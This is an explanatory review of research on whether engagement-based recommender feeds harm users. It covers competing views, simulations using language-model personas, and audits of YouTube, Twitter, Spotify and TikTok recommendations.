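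Another worry is that "what people really value" will come to mean what experts think they should value. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) raise the harder question of whether a platform should refuse someone's explicit request for dieting videos if it can infer that the person has an eating disorder and research shows that such videos harm people who have one.

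### Asking people as well as watching them

Most people who hold this view would keep engagement data and use scarcer evidence to interpret it. Moehring and colleagues would give more weight to deliberate signals, such as survey answers, bookmarks and settings, though they admit that even a long comment can be an impulsive rant. They want to correct an imbalance in the behavioural data. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), fast emotional reactions make up a disproportionate share of that data, so a system trained on it learns more about how people react than about how they reflect.

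Milli and colleagues built a version of this at Twitter. They estimated the probability that a user valued a tweet, given everything the user did with it. This required one action with a known meaning, so they assumed that nobody presses the "See less often" button on a tweet they value. They fitted the model to three days of data on notifications that recommended tweets. From a starting point of 50%, a click raised the estimated probability to 65%, watching a video to 77% and a reply to 93%.

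These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Users often click on a tweet before deciding to press the button, and when Milli and colleagues left this link out, a click lowered the probability to 32%. The high figure for replies is also suspect, because the model counts someone who replies in anger and never presses the button as having valued the tweet. The method was meant to avoid this mistake.

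Anwar and colleagues design for the fact that people don't always choose what they say they want. They give each item an enrichment value and a temptation value, and assume that people choose by a weighted sum of the two. In the invented example below, enrichment has a weight of 0.3 and temptation has a weight of 0.7.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 1 | 3.7 |
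| Drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Reality show | 3 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 8 | 5.9 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user leaves to scroll elsewhere and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends all three programmes, the user picks the reality show and gets 3. The user gets the most, 6, if the platform recommends the drama and leaves out the reality show. For a student who ought to be revising, it may be best to recommend nothing.

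A platform can't observe either value directly, so Anwar and colleagues estimate both by comparing choices with ratings, assuming that temptation affects ratings less than it affects choices. They think the approach suits Netflix or YouTube better than social feeds, where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same.

Ranking by engagement doesn't avoid paternalism, because someone still has to decide how much each action counts. Someone at Twitter decided that a reply was worth 27 likes. Letting people choose their own settings doesn't avoid it either, because the default strongly affects what they choose. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when hiding them was optional, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. It is hard to treat either figure as a measure of what people want.

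In their 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues propose a target that leaves more of the judgement to users. They suggest showing people a summary of their past month's recommendations and use, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how well it matched their goals. This would produce very little data, and people could still flatter themselves. But they would be judging a month they had lived through, which is harder to idealise than a list of films they intend to watch.

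### What the view predicts

If this view is right, the gap between engagement and value should appear immediately, on single posts, even if people's tastes haven't changed and the ranker optimises only for the user's next action. Researchers auditing Twitter and X can check for this gap by asking people about the posts in their feeds. A gap that appeared only after months of use would fit Russell's account better.

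Kleinberg and colleagues' model also predicts that satisfaction will fall as visits grow longer, at least beyond a certain length, if impulse outlasts interest (*p* greater than *q*), and will eventually rise if interest outlasts impulse. A company could check this with a short survey after each visit, and could do so separately for gossip and science videos.

Another test, related to experiments on self-control, is to interrupt people with a prompt to take a break. If the model is right, many of those watching on impulse should leave and be glad they did, while the prompt should make little difference to people who still want to watch. If feeds simply give people what they want, the prompt should do little more than annoy them. The model also allows for heavy users who suddenly delete the app because they foresee that they won't stop after one item. People who had merely lost interest would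 be more likely to leave gradually, making shorter visits first.

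## The view that feeds mainly reflect demand and social structure

Russell and the critics of engagement disagree about how recommenders do harm, but both treat them as a main cause of it. Sceptics doubt this for two reasons. Some think people watch extreme or false material because they already want it, and that producers make it because people watch. Others think that following, sharing and competing for status would split people into camps and concentrate attention even if no company ranked posts by engagement.

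### An audience waiting for a supplier

In *Right-Wing YouTube* (2022), the political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips argue that much of the audience for far-right videos may have existed before the videos did. They were responding to the claim that YouTube's recommendations turn moderate viewers into far-right ones.

On the supply side, YouTube made political video very cheap to produce. One person with a webcam can record an hour of talk in an hour, without the crew that a television programme needs. YouTube pays creators a share of advertising revenue, and fans can send them money directly. The psychologist Jordan Peterson made more than $33,000 a month from one donation site before he closed his account. A creator can therefore make a living from a small, devoted audience that no broadcaster would serve.

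Unemployment, isolation and resentment had already made some people, especially men, receptive to far-right ideas. Phones and headphones then gave them many more hours to watch or listen. If nobody had made far-right programmes for them before, a surge in viewing may only mean that supply had caught up with existing demand.

Munger and Phillips tracked 35 right-wing channels, which they sorted into conservatives, an openly white-nationalist "alt-right" and an "alt-lite" in between. Views of the two more extreme groups rose from 2013 to 2016, then fell steeply from the middle of 2017, although both groups were uploading more videos. The fall began before YouTube started demoting far-right material in January 2019. Conservative channels kept or enlarged their audiences over the same period. Munger and Phillips suspect that many viewers of the more extreme channels had been conservatives who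 watched them because they couldn't find anything closer to their own views, and who left when they could.

These figures count against the view that far-right videos plus a recommender must produce ever more far-right viewers. But an audience can shrink while some of its members grow more extreme, and totals would not show this. Munger and Phillips accept that recommendations may still matter a lot, and that earlier changes to the ranking could have caused the fall. When they returned to the data in May 2020, old conservative videos had gained so many views that the original pattern was hard to see. Horta Ribeiro (2019), whose research had traced commenters moving towards far-right channels, agreed that an early version of Munger and Phillips's paper touched on a key issue.

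*The YouTube Apparatus* (Munger, 2024) centres the theory on audience measurement. This makes the theory similar to the producers' feedback loop, because creators adapt to an audience that the ranking has partly brought them.

### Most people see very little of it

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, makes a similar argument about false and extremist content in general. It concludes that most people rarely see such content, and that the few who see a lot of it usually have strong motives to look for it.

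People who hold this view think public debate goes wrong partly because it cites large numbers without denominators. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Averages also hide how unevenly exposure is spread. Around the same election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites, so the average person in that group saw about 400 times as many as the average person outside it. Share counts also mislead, because what people share publicly differs from what they read in private. Among links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7% of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data.

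Budak and colleagues cite the case of Parler, a social network popular with the far right, as evidence of demand. When it went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, overall consumption of fringe content did not measurably fall, because people moved to similar sites. Demand persisted without Parler, though this doesn't show where the demand came from. They also interpret studies of YouTube viewing and a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram as evidence that algorithms play a smaller role than the public thinks. The economist David Rothschild, one of the group, says in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

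This view leaves out mental health, and it rests mostly on research from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false and extremist content, partly because platforms do less about it there. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the United States. They also acknowledge that the problem may have been worse before Facebook and YouTube responded to criticism.

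### A simulated network

The other sceptical position would hold even if nobody went looking for extreme content. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested it by building a small social network of 500 artificial users. The language model GPT-4o mini played each user from a written persona, which was based on a real respondent to a US election survey and included the user's age, religion, party, opinions and hobbies.

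The simulation ran for 10,000 steps. At each step, one user saw some news headlines and a feed of ten posts, and could write a post, repost one or follow someone. Five of the posts came from accounts the user followed. The other five came from accounts the user didn't follow, and were more likely to appear if other users had reposted them.

In five runs, about 92% of the follow links between partisan users stayed within one party. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but partisanship explained only about 1% of the variation.

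Larooij and Törnberg attribute this to reposting. When a user reposts something in anger or approval, their followers see its author and may follow that person too. Partisan reactions therefore determine who becomes visible, and so what people can react to next. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), which uses a different simulation, also found that allowing reposts greatly affected whether echo chambers formed.

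They then tried six changes that reformers have proposed.

| Change | Following across party lines | Concentration of attention | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' newest posts | no improvement | much lower | larger |
| Favour posts with few reposts | no measurable change | lower | no measurable change |
| Favour posts from the other party | little change | little change | little change |
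| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts (a form of bridging) | up from 8% to 13% of links | slightly higher | much smaller |
| Hide follower and repost counts | little change | little change | little change |
| Hide biographies | little change | slightly higher | little change |

The basic version of Larooij and Törnberg's simulated network used a simple engagement ranking, because it chose strangers' posts by their reposts. Their conclusion that the network's problems arose without a recommendation algorithm is therefore not quite true of that version. The version that showed strangers' newest posts is a better test. In that version, the most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203, and the Gini coefficient for followers (0 if everyone has the same number, 1 if one person has them all) fell from 0.83 to 0.51. So in this simulation, the ranking caused much of the inequality in attention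 but not the partisan sorting.

The researchers treat the small improvements as upper limits because they made each change more extreme than a real company would. However, the four ranking changes affected only the half of the feed that came from accounts users didn't follow. A platform that also reordered posts from followed accounts might achieve more.

### Can a language model stand in for a voter?

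In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) showed how much such results depend on the personas. They used the same simulation framework, kept the platform fixed and removed statements from the personas one type at a time. A full persona might describe a user who is a strong Democrat, voted for Joe Biden, loves scientists and hates Donald Trump.

Simulated users with full personas almost never followed anyone from the other party. Every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. Deleting the loves and hates from the personas barely changed the network. Deleting the party label as well made it much more integrated, even though the personas still included the user's ideology and the issues they cared about. Removing the vote too brought the share of cross-party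 links close to the 21.5% found among US state legislators on Twitter. The pattern held across several language models, including the newer GPT-5.4 mini.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from turning survey answers into instructions. Survey respondents have to give opinions even on things they seldom think about. Once those opinions are in a prompt, the model acts on all of them all the time, while a real person who dislikes Republicans may spend the evening reading about gardening. Weakening the personas did not solve the problem, because no version matched all the real data. Deleting the loves and hates from the personas brought users' feelings about the parties into line with the survey but left the network segregated. The deletions that corrected the segregation made those feelings too mild.

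This weakens the finding that most reforms fail. If a simulated user will rarely follow someone from the other party, changing the feed can't do much to alter that. Rerunning all six changes with less partisan personas would show how much the result depends on the platform.

Other work points to the same bias. Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, had six language models choose friends for 50 personas. The best produced networks that resembled real ones in density and clustering, but all six exaggerated how strongly people choose friends who share their politics. Adding hobbies to the personas didn't help, because the models had picked politically stereotyped hobbies. Matching a network's overall level of political sorting isn't enough, because two simulated networks can be equally sorted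 and still surround the same person with a different mix of partisans, according to *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026).

Simulated discussions can also understate conflict. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that models trained to be helpful and harmless often drift towards agreement in these discussions.

Simulating users with LLM agents still has some use. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose contributors include Meta staff, simulated 13,835 users and tested three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. One way was to add news to the feed, and a comparable study of real people had found an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount added. Moving news up the feed worked best in the simulation, so ranking mattered a good deal for engagement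 with verified news.

### The radicalisation that did not happen

If real feeds worked the way simple models of feedback loops do, most users would have become extremists years ago. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, an interest that grows by 10% with each showing rises from 1 to nearly 14,000 after 100 showings, and a heavy TikTok user could see 100 videos in a day. Trilling (2024), in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, asks how feedback loops can be common when extremism on this scale is not.

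One answer is that some loops correct themselves. Someone who sees too much sport gets bored and clicks on something else, and the recommender then offers less sport. Trilling describes an experimental news app in which people stopped clicking on recommendations after seeing too many similar ones. Effects also level off, because the tenth video about a subject teaches less than the first and opinions can only get so extreme. Outside influences also limit the loops, as Stray and colleagues argue.

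A small addition to the model shows what these brakes can do. Suppose that each showing still increases the interest by 10%, but that boredom and outside influences pull it back towards its starting level of 1 with strength *c*:

$$\mu_{t+1}=1.1\,\mu_t-c\,(\mu_t-1)$$

If *c* is 0.2, the interest rises to 2 and stays there. If *c* is 0.11, it settles at 11. If *c* is 0.1 or less, it never settles.

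The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the absence of radicalisation among most users is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it seems. It rules out a runaway loop for most people, but a feed could still have doubled everyone's interest in something before its effect levelled off. The same feed could also have a mild effect on someone with a busy social life and a drastic one on someone without. Munger and Phillips count isolation among the sources of demand for far-right videos, but it could equally matter because isolated people lack the social contact that would limit a feed's effect.

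Trilling accepts that feedback loops sometimes get out of control. He mentions the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar and the attack on the US Capitol, both of which researchers have linked to social media. Members of small radical groups hear mostly from each other, overestimate how many people agree with them and become more vocal, which can win them more support.

### Where the demand came from

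The most serious objection to the demand argument is that earlier recommendations may have shaped what people now want to watch. Suppose someone subscribes to an extremist channel and watches it every evening. A researcher who records how the person reached each video will see a deliberate choice. But the person may have found the channel through a recommendation two years earlier, and may have liked it less then.

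Among the sceptics, Budak and colleagues acknowledge that feedback loops make it hard to separate demand from the algorithm's influence. Munger and Phillips similarly acknowledge that it is hard to separate the effect of viewers' circumstances from the persuasive effect of the videos. Evidence that viewers of extremist channels had expressed racial resentment before the study supports the sceptics' case only if that resentment also preceded years of exposure.

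A recommender can also matter without changing anyone's mind. Munger and Phillips attribute the new far-right audience partly to how efficiently YouTube matches videos with the people who want them. They think the real threat is the communities this matching can create, in which viewers who would never otherwise have met pay their favourite creators and harden one another's views.

Harm concentrated among a few users can still be large. On a platform with 200 million users, 1% is two million people, and very few people are needed to carry out an attack. People who never see the original posts may still feel the effects. Trilling describes how fringe groups say extreme things to attract journalists, whose reports carry the message much further. Berger (2024), a critic of the paper by Budak and colleagues, notes that it refutes three very specific claims. Showing that average exposure is low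 does not rule out these other routes to harm. Budak and colleagues themselves want platforms to be accountable for what happens among the heaviest consumers, where they think the risk of violence is greatest.

### What would prove the sceptics wrong

Budak and colleagues would accept evidence from experiments that vary access to a platform, or to one of its features, and reliably measure the results. They particularly want them done on heavy consumers of false and extremist content. If switching off recommendations for a random half of these people reduced their total consumption of such content, including on other sites, and later softened their views, demand alone could not explain the change. They doubt that anyone can measure social media's overall effect on society, just as nobody can measure television's.

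Stray and colleagues propose detecting a complete loop by running separate experiments on each of its links, with the same measures throughout. For example, a browser extension could secretly engage with extreme videos on a volunteer's behalf, to see how the recommendations change. Another experiment would add such videos to people's feeds and survey those people about their sympathy for violence. Trilling would instead follow fewer people and measure them far more often, since a survey repeated three or four times can miss a loop that starts and finishes within a week.

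On the supply side, Munger's *Social Data Research Fellowship* project set out to test whether viewers' comments on a channel's early videos predict its later videos. If they do, the audience is leading the creator. If extremist creators say the same things whatever their viewers write, they are ideologues, and removing the financial reward would not stop them.

The claim about social structure needs a different test, such as randomly assigning whole communities on a real network to different feeds, so that people's feeds change along with those of their friends and the accounts they follow. If Larooij and Törnberg are right, communities without engagement ranking should become just as divided by party as those with it.

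## Do recommendations narrow or shift what people choose?

Recommendations change what people consume only if people would otherwise have consumed something else. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who goes to Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended winter hat. Anyone counting clicks would credit the recommender, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Estimates based on such counts, which attribute roughly 10–30% of a site's activity to recommenders, are therefore probably too high.

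Simulations can show what the same users would choose with and without a recommender, but their results depend heavily on how the simulated users choose.

### Different choices from the same tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose tastes never change. At each step, every user picks one item they haven't had before, based on how much they expect to like it and how high it is in the recommended list. The model multiplies the appeal of the item in place *n* by *n*<sup>−0.8</sup>, so the second item keeps about 57% of its appeal.

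Suppose a user values a jazz album at 0.6 and a pop album at 0.5. If the system lists pop first, the pop album scores 0.5 and the jazz album, in second place, scores 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.34, so the user picks pop. If the system lists jazz first, the same user picks jazz. When the user picks pop, the log records that choice, and the system is more likely to put pop first again after retraining, even though the user's taste hasn't changed.

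Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with an ideal one that knew everyone's true tastes. They measured how much similar users' histories overlapped beyond the overlap the ideal recommender produced. This excess rose slightly and then fell when they trained each recommender once, but it kept growing when they retrained at every step, with no matching gain in how much users liked what they got. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had converged the most, perhaps because the models fit unusual tastes badly.

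This is the clearest demonstration that retraining, rather than recommendation in general, can make people's choices converge. But users in the model can't leave, or skip a turn when the list is poor.

### The diversity paradox

People's consumption can become more alike without each person's consumption getting narrower. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, imagine four people who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender gets all four to consume both A and B, each person's consumption becomes more varied, but the group consumes two items instead of four. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

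Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found the diversity paradox in a simulation based on Amazon purchases. Four months later, largely the same team concluded in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) that half of the paradox was an illusion. They used the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm to simulate the following two years.

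Each simulated person makes as many purchases, or plays as many tracks, as the real person did that day. Each time, they pick from the recommender's top 20 with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and are more likely to pick higher-scoring items. Otherwise they choose for themselves from a set of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they have often chosen before and 20% random items they have never tried. At the end of each month, the simulation updates these sets and retrains the recommender on the choices made so far. After the first year, it retrains only on the original records and the latest twelve months of choices. Barlacchi and colleagues ran the simulation with eight recommenders and adoption rates from 0 to 1.

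Barlacchi and colleagues measured individual diversity with a Gini coefficient, which is higher the more unevenly a person spreads their choices over the items in their history. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates spread their listening more evenly under every recommender. On Amazon the differences were small, and with some recommenders diversity was slightly lower at intermediate adoption rates. But when they held the adoption rate fixed and followed people month by month, individual diversity started at a level that depended on the rate and fell at every rate, on both services and under every recommender.

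Barlacchi and colleagues go too far in concluding that the apparent gain in diversity is illusory. Suppose a group's average Gini coefficient rises from 0.3 to 0.5 without recommendations and from 0.2 to 0.4 with them. Listening becomes less even in both cases, but it is more even with the recommender at every point. Comparing results at different adoption rates isolates the recommender's effect, while the change over time also includes the effects of everything else in the simulation.

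Much of the fall in diversity may come from the rule for choosing without the recommender, which steers people towards bestsellers and their own past favourites. Barlacchi and colleagues report that diversity falls at all adoption rates, and they tested a rate of 0, where nobody follows any recommendations. If diversity falls at that rate too, the recommender can't be causing that fall.

The measure itself may also contribute, because it covers a person's whole history. Suppose someone alternates between buying coffee and buying a product they have never bought before. Their Gini coefficient rises from 0.17 after four purchases to 0.41 after 20, although their habits haven't changed.

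The other half of the paradox is better supported, at least on Amazon, because the evidence compares different adoption rates. Under the recommender that concentrated demand most, the Gini coefficient for purchases across all products was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. When the adoption rate rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee rose 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell 86%. With three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between two customers' purchase histories more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption.

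There was little sign of this on Last.fm. The most popular music gained plays mainly from people who already listened to it. Under at least one recommender, listening became more even because people divided their time differently among familiar artists, with little exploration of new ones.

Simulations with other choice rules give other results. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulates users who pick at random from a list of 30. Some algorithms make their consumption less diverse over time, while others don't. The paper also describes an earlier simulation by Zhang and colleagues in which relying more on recommendations made consumption less diverse, the reverse of the Last.fm result. Until someone establishes how real people choose, simulations can't even settle whether recommendations make an individual's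 consumption more or less diverse.

### Listening on Spotify

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, found that users who listened more through recommendations heard a less varied set of songs. Users whose listening became more varied over time also came to rely less on recommendations. Recommendations may have narrowed their listening, or people who wanted more variety may have stopped using them.

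Holtz and colleagues used a randomised experiment, which avoids this problem. For two weeks in spring 2019, 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never played a podcast on the service saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home page. One group got personalised suggestions based on their music listening. The other got the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

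Personalisation raised podcast streams by 29%, though only from about 0.08 to 0.10 per user, mostly because more people tried a podcast. Among those who did, the variety of categories each person listened to was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions, while differences between people were 6% greater. Each person's listening was narrower and the group's was broader, which is the reverse of the diversity paradox. Because personalisation also changed who tried podcasts, the 11.5% difference is partly between different kinds of people. But Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who would have tried one either way, and found that their listening narrowed too.

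An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, which Holtz and colleagues discuss, found the usual paradox, in which individual variety stayed the same or rose while total variety fell. The two experiments may conflict partly because they measured different things, since counting categories can give a different answer from counting products. The answer also depends on what recommendations are compared with. A personalised list looks narrow beside a mixed list of hits, but might look broad beside someone's own habits or the radio. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared people's streaming histories with French radio stations and found that the stations usually repeated themselves more but often played more songs by less popular artists. On the streaming services, recommendations from algorithms and from human editors could have opposite effects on the variety of people's listening, depending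 on the listener.

The suggestions in the Spotify experiment stayed the same for two weeks and disappeared once someone had played a podcast, so the experiment didn't test the feedback loop. The personalised group also played 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, which Holtz and colleagues take as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences. But people may just have been returning to a show they had found on the home page. After the experiment, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and in some cases vanished. What people played had changed because the list in front of them had changed, and two weeks of personalised suggestions had little lasting effect, though longer exposure might have more.

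### From channel to channel on YouTube

Researchers studying YouTube have mostly asked whether its recommendations lead people to extreme political videos. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the political channels into the alt-right, the milder alt-lite and the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ.

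In 2018, about 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos had, in an earlier year, commented only on videos from the two milder groups of channels. No more than 6% had started with the large media channels that Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues used for comparison. People were therefore moving towards more extreme channels, but we can't tell from comments how they found those channels.

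"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" collected more than two million recommendations and simulated a user clicking through them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel, five clicks on recommended channels led to an alt-right channel about 4% of the time. Through recommended videos, the figure was about 0.05%. The recommendations were not personalised, so the audit did not test how a user's choices affect later recommendations.

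*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues that audits using bots with no viewing history probably underestimate the problem. Two earlier audits of this kind found that about 5% and 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels. A bot that first watches partisan videos gives the recommender a viewing history to learn from, as a real user does. Audits with such bots have generally found that blindly following recommendations leads to more partisan material.

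*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) draws on data from 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension log their visits to YouTube and the recommendations beside each video between July and December 2020. Only 6% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 15% watched something from an "alternative" one, a category that includes Joe Rogan's podcast and much of the alt-lite. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

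Chen and colleagues then counted how often someone went down a "rabbit hole", adding one condition at a time.

| Condition | Share of participants | Share of video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| ...which was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| ...and to which they didn't subscribe | 4.7% | 0.02% |
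| ...nor to any other channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

About half of all views of alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, for instance through links on other social media.

The last two conditions make the count strict. When someone was watching an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos. The count excludes subscribers who follow such recommendations, regardless of how they first found the channel. Chen and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound and note that the people most open to these videos may have found them before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019.

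### Bots with a real person's history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels, and gave each history to four bots. All four first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, another a random sidebar video, and the third a random video from the home page.

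The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person. The difference was small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. The difference didn't noticeably grow or shrink over the 60 videos, so there was no sign of a runaway loop.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate user watched. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few were still on the home page after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the home page but made no difference to the sidebar.

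Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that people choose more partisan videos than they would get by following recommendations blindly. It doesn't show what people would watch without recommendations, because no bot watched YouTube without them and the real people saw them when choosing videos.

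Suppose two of every ten suggested videos are extreme. A bot choosing at random will watch extreme videos 20% of the time, while a user who always picks them will watch only extreme videos. Under the experiment's method, the whole gap of 80 percentage points counts as the user's preference. But if the user could have found extreme videos only half the time without the suggestions, the recommender has doubled how many they watch.

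The result also applies only to YouTube after 2019 and to people watching on a computer. The bots fit months of viewing into two or three days, so the experiment could have missed anything the recommender does more slowly.

### The amplification paradox

Audits find that recommendations lead to extreme videos, but real people mostly reach those videos in other ways. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) named this puzzle in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* and used a simulation to show how both findings could be true.

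In one simulation, 600 users had fixed tastes ranging from far left to far right, and there were 600 items to choose from. Extreme items appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender suggested 20 items at a time, based on what the ten most similar users had consumed. In the first test, users clicked at random, as bots in many audits do. Extreme items made up a growing share of their suggestions, wherever they started. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps.

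In the second test, users chose according to their tastes. They never consumed a larger share of extreme items than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Most people ignored the extreme suggestions, and the recommender learned from that. The same thing could happen with non-political videos, such as ones about Japanese carpentry.

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West present the model as an existence proof. It shows that the findings can be consistent with each other, but not that its explanation is the reason they differ on YouTube. The model also assumes that tastes are fixed, so it leaves out people coming to like the extreme items they see. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that bots that blindly followed recommendations still ended up with more moderate videos than real people did, so there may now be less of a paradox to explain. They object that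 some earlier audits trained bots on more extreme material than any real user watches.

The same caution applies to TikTok. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) summarises earlier audits that disagree. One found that new accounts saw extra right-leaning videos, while established accounts drifted towards their own side. Another found a push to the right even for accounts that had started with left-leaning videos, and a third found a drift towards far-right videos that nobody had looked for. TikTok's recommendations rely heavily on how long someone stays on a video, so a bot's rule for when to swipe away could affect the result as much as the political leaning it was given. Data donations, in which real users share their viewing records with researchers, avoid this problem but, like Chen and colleagues' browsing data, lack a comparison with another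 system.

The measured effects of recommendations can also depend on how long an audit runs. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that amplification of high-reach content was 14.5% on the first day but 3.3% over the first week, after which it stayed level. Left-leaning content started 21.7% below the baseline, and this gap narrowed to 6.2%. A self-reinforcing loop would have made these effects grow. They probably shrank because the algorithm had little data on the accounts at first, so an audit that stops after a day may mistake temporary effects for lasting ones.

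### A longer experiment

Companies could already run a better test. Holtz and colleagues mention that Spotify keeps some randomly chosen users out of its home-page experiments for long periods. A platform could give all its new users the same feed for a month, then randomly divide them into three groups for at least a year. The first group would keep a non-personalised feed. The second would get recommendations based only on their activity in that first month, and the third would get recommendations that kept updating based on their activity.

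Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of personalisation, as the Spotify experiment did over two weeks. Comparing the second and third would measure the effect of the loop, which no experiment described here has isolated in real users. To keep the groups separate, the company would have to train each group's model only on that group's data.

Researchers would need to measure the variety of what people consumed each month, because a measure based on whole histories can change even when people's habits don't. They would also need to record what people watched elsewhere, since half the views of extremist videos on YouTube start outside the site. To learn anything about the 1% or so of people who watch most of the extreme material, they would need very large groups or groups with a larger share of heavy viewers.

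If the third group's choices became steadily narrower or more extreme than the second group's, the feedback loop would be changing what people consume, not just reflecting it. Giving everyone the same feed at the end would show whether their tastes had also changed. If the groups soon made similar choices again, as they did on Spotify, the recommender would have changed only what was easiest to find.

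## Do feeds show people what they say they value?

To find out whether engagement ranking gives people what they want, researchers have shown them posts from their own feeds and asked.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what 806 American Twitter users were shown in February 2023 with what they said they wanted to see. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets in each person's algorithmic feed, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" to whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one. They also judged the author's emotions, their own, and whether political tweets expressed hostility to the other side.

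The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 SD, and among political tweets the gap was 0.75 SD. The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 SD. Readers felt angrier after reading the algorithm's tweets (0.27 SD), though also slightly happier (0.12 SD). They also felt worse about the other side by 0.17 SD, but this measures their reaction to single tweets, not a lasting change in attitude. The differences in anger and hostility were similar when the tweets were rated by the language model GPT-4 rather than by readers.

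People wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06 SD) but wanted its political tweets less (−0.18 SD), so its overall advantage probably came from tweets about other things. Only the algorithm's feed could include tweets from strangers, so the lower rating for political tweets may partly reflect a dislike of hearing about politics from strangers. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey, and more of them were Democrats (56% compared with 43%).

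### What people would pick instead

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and almost all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

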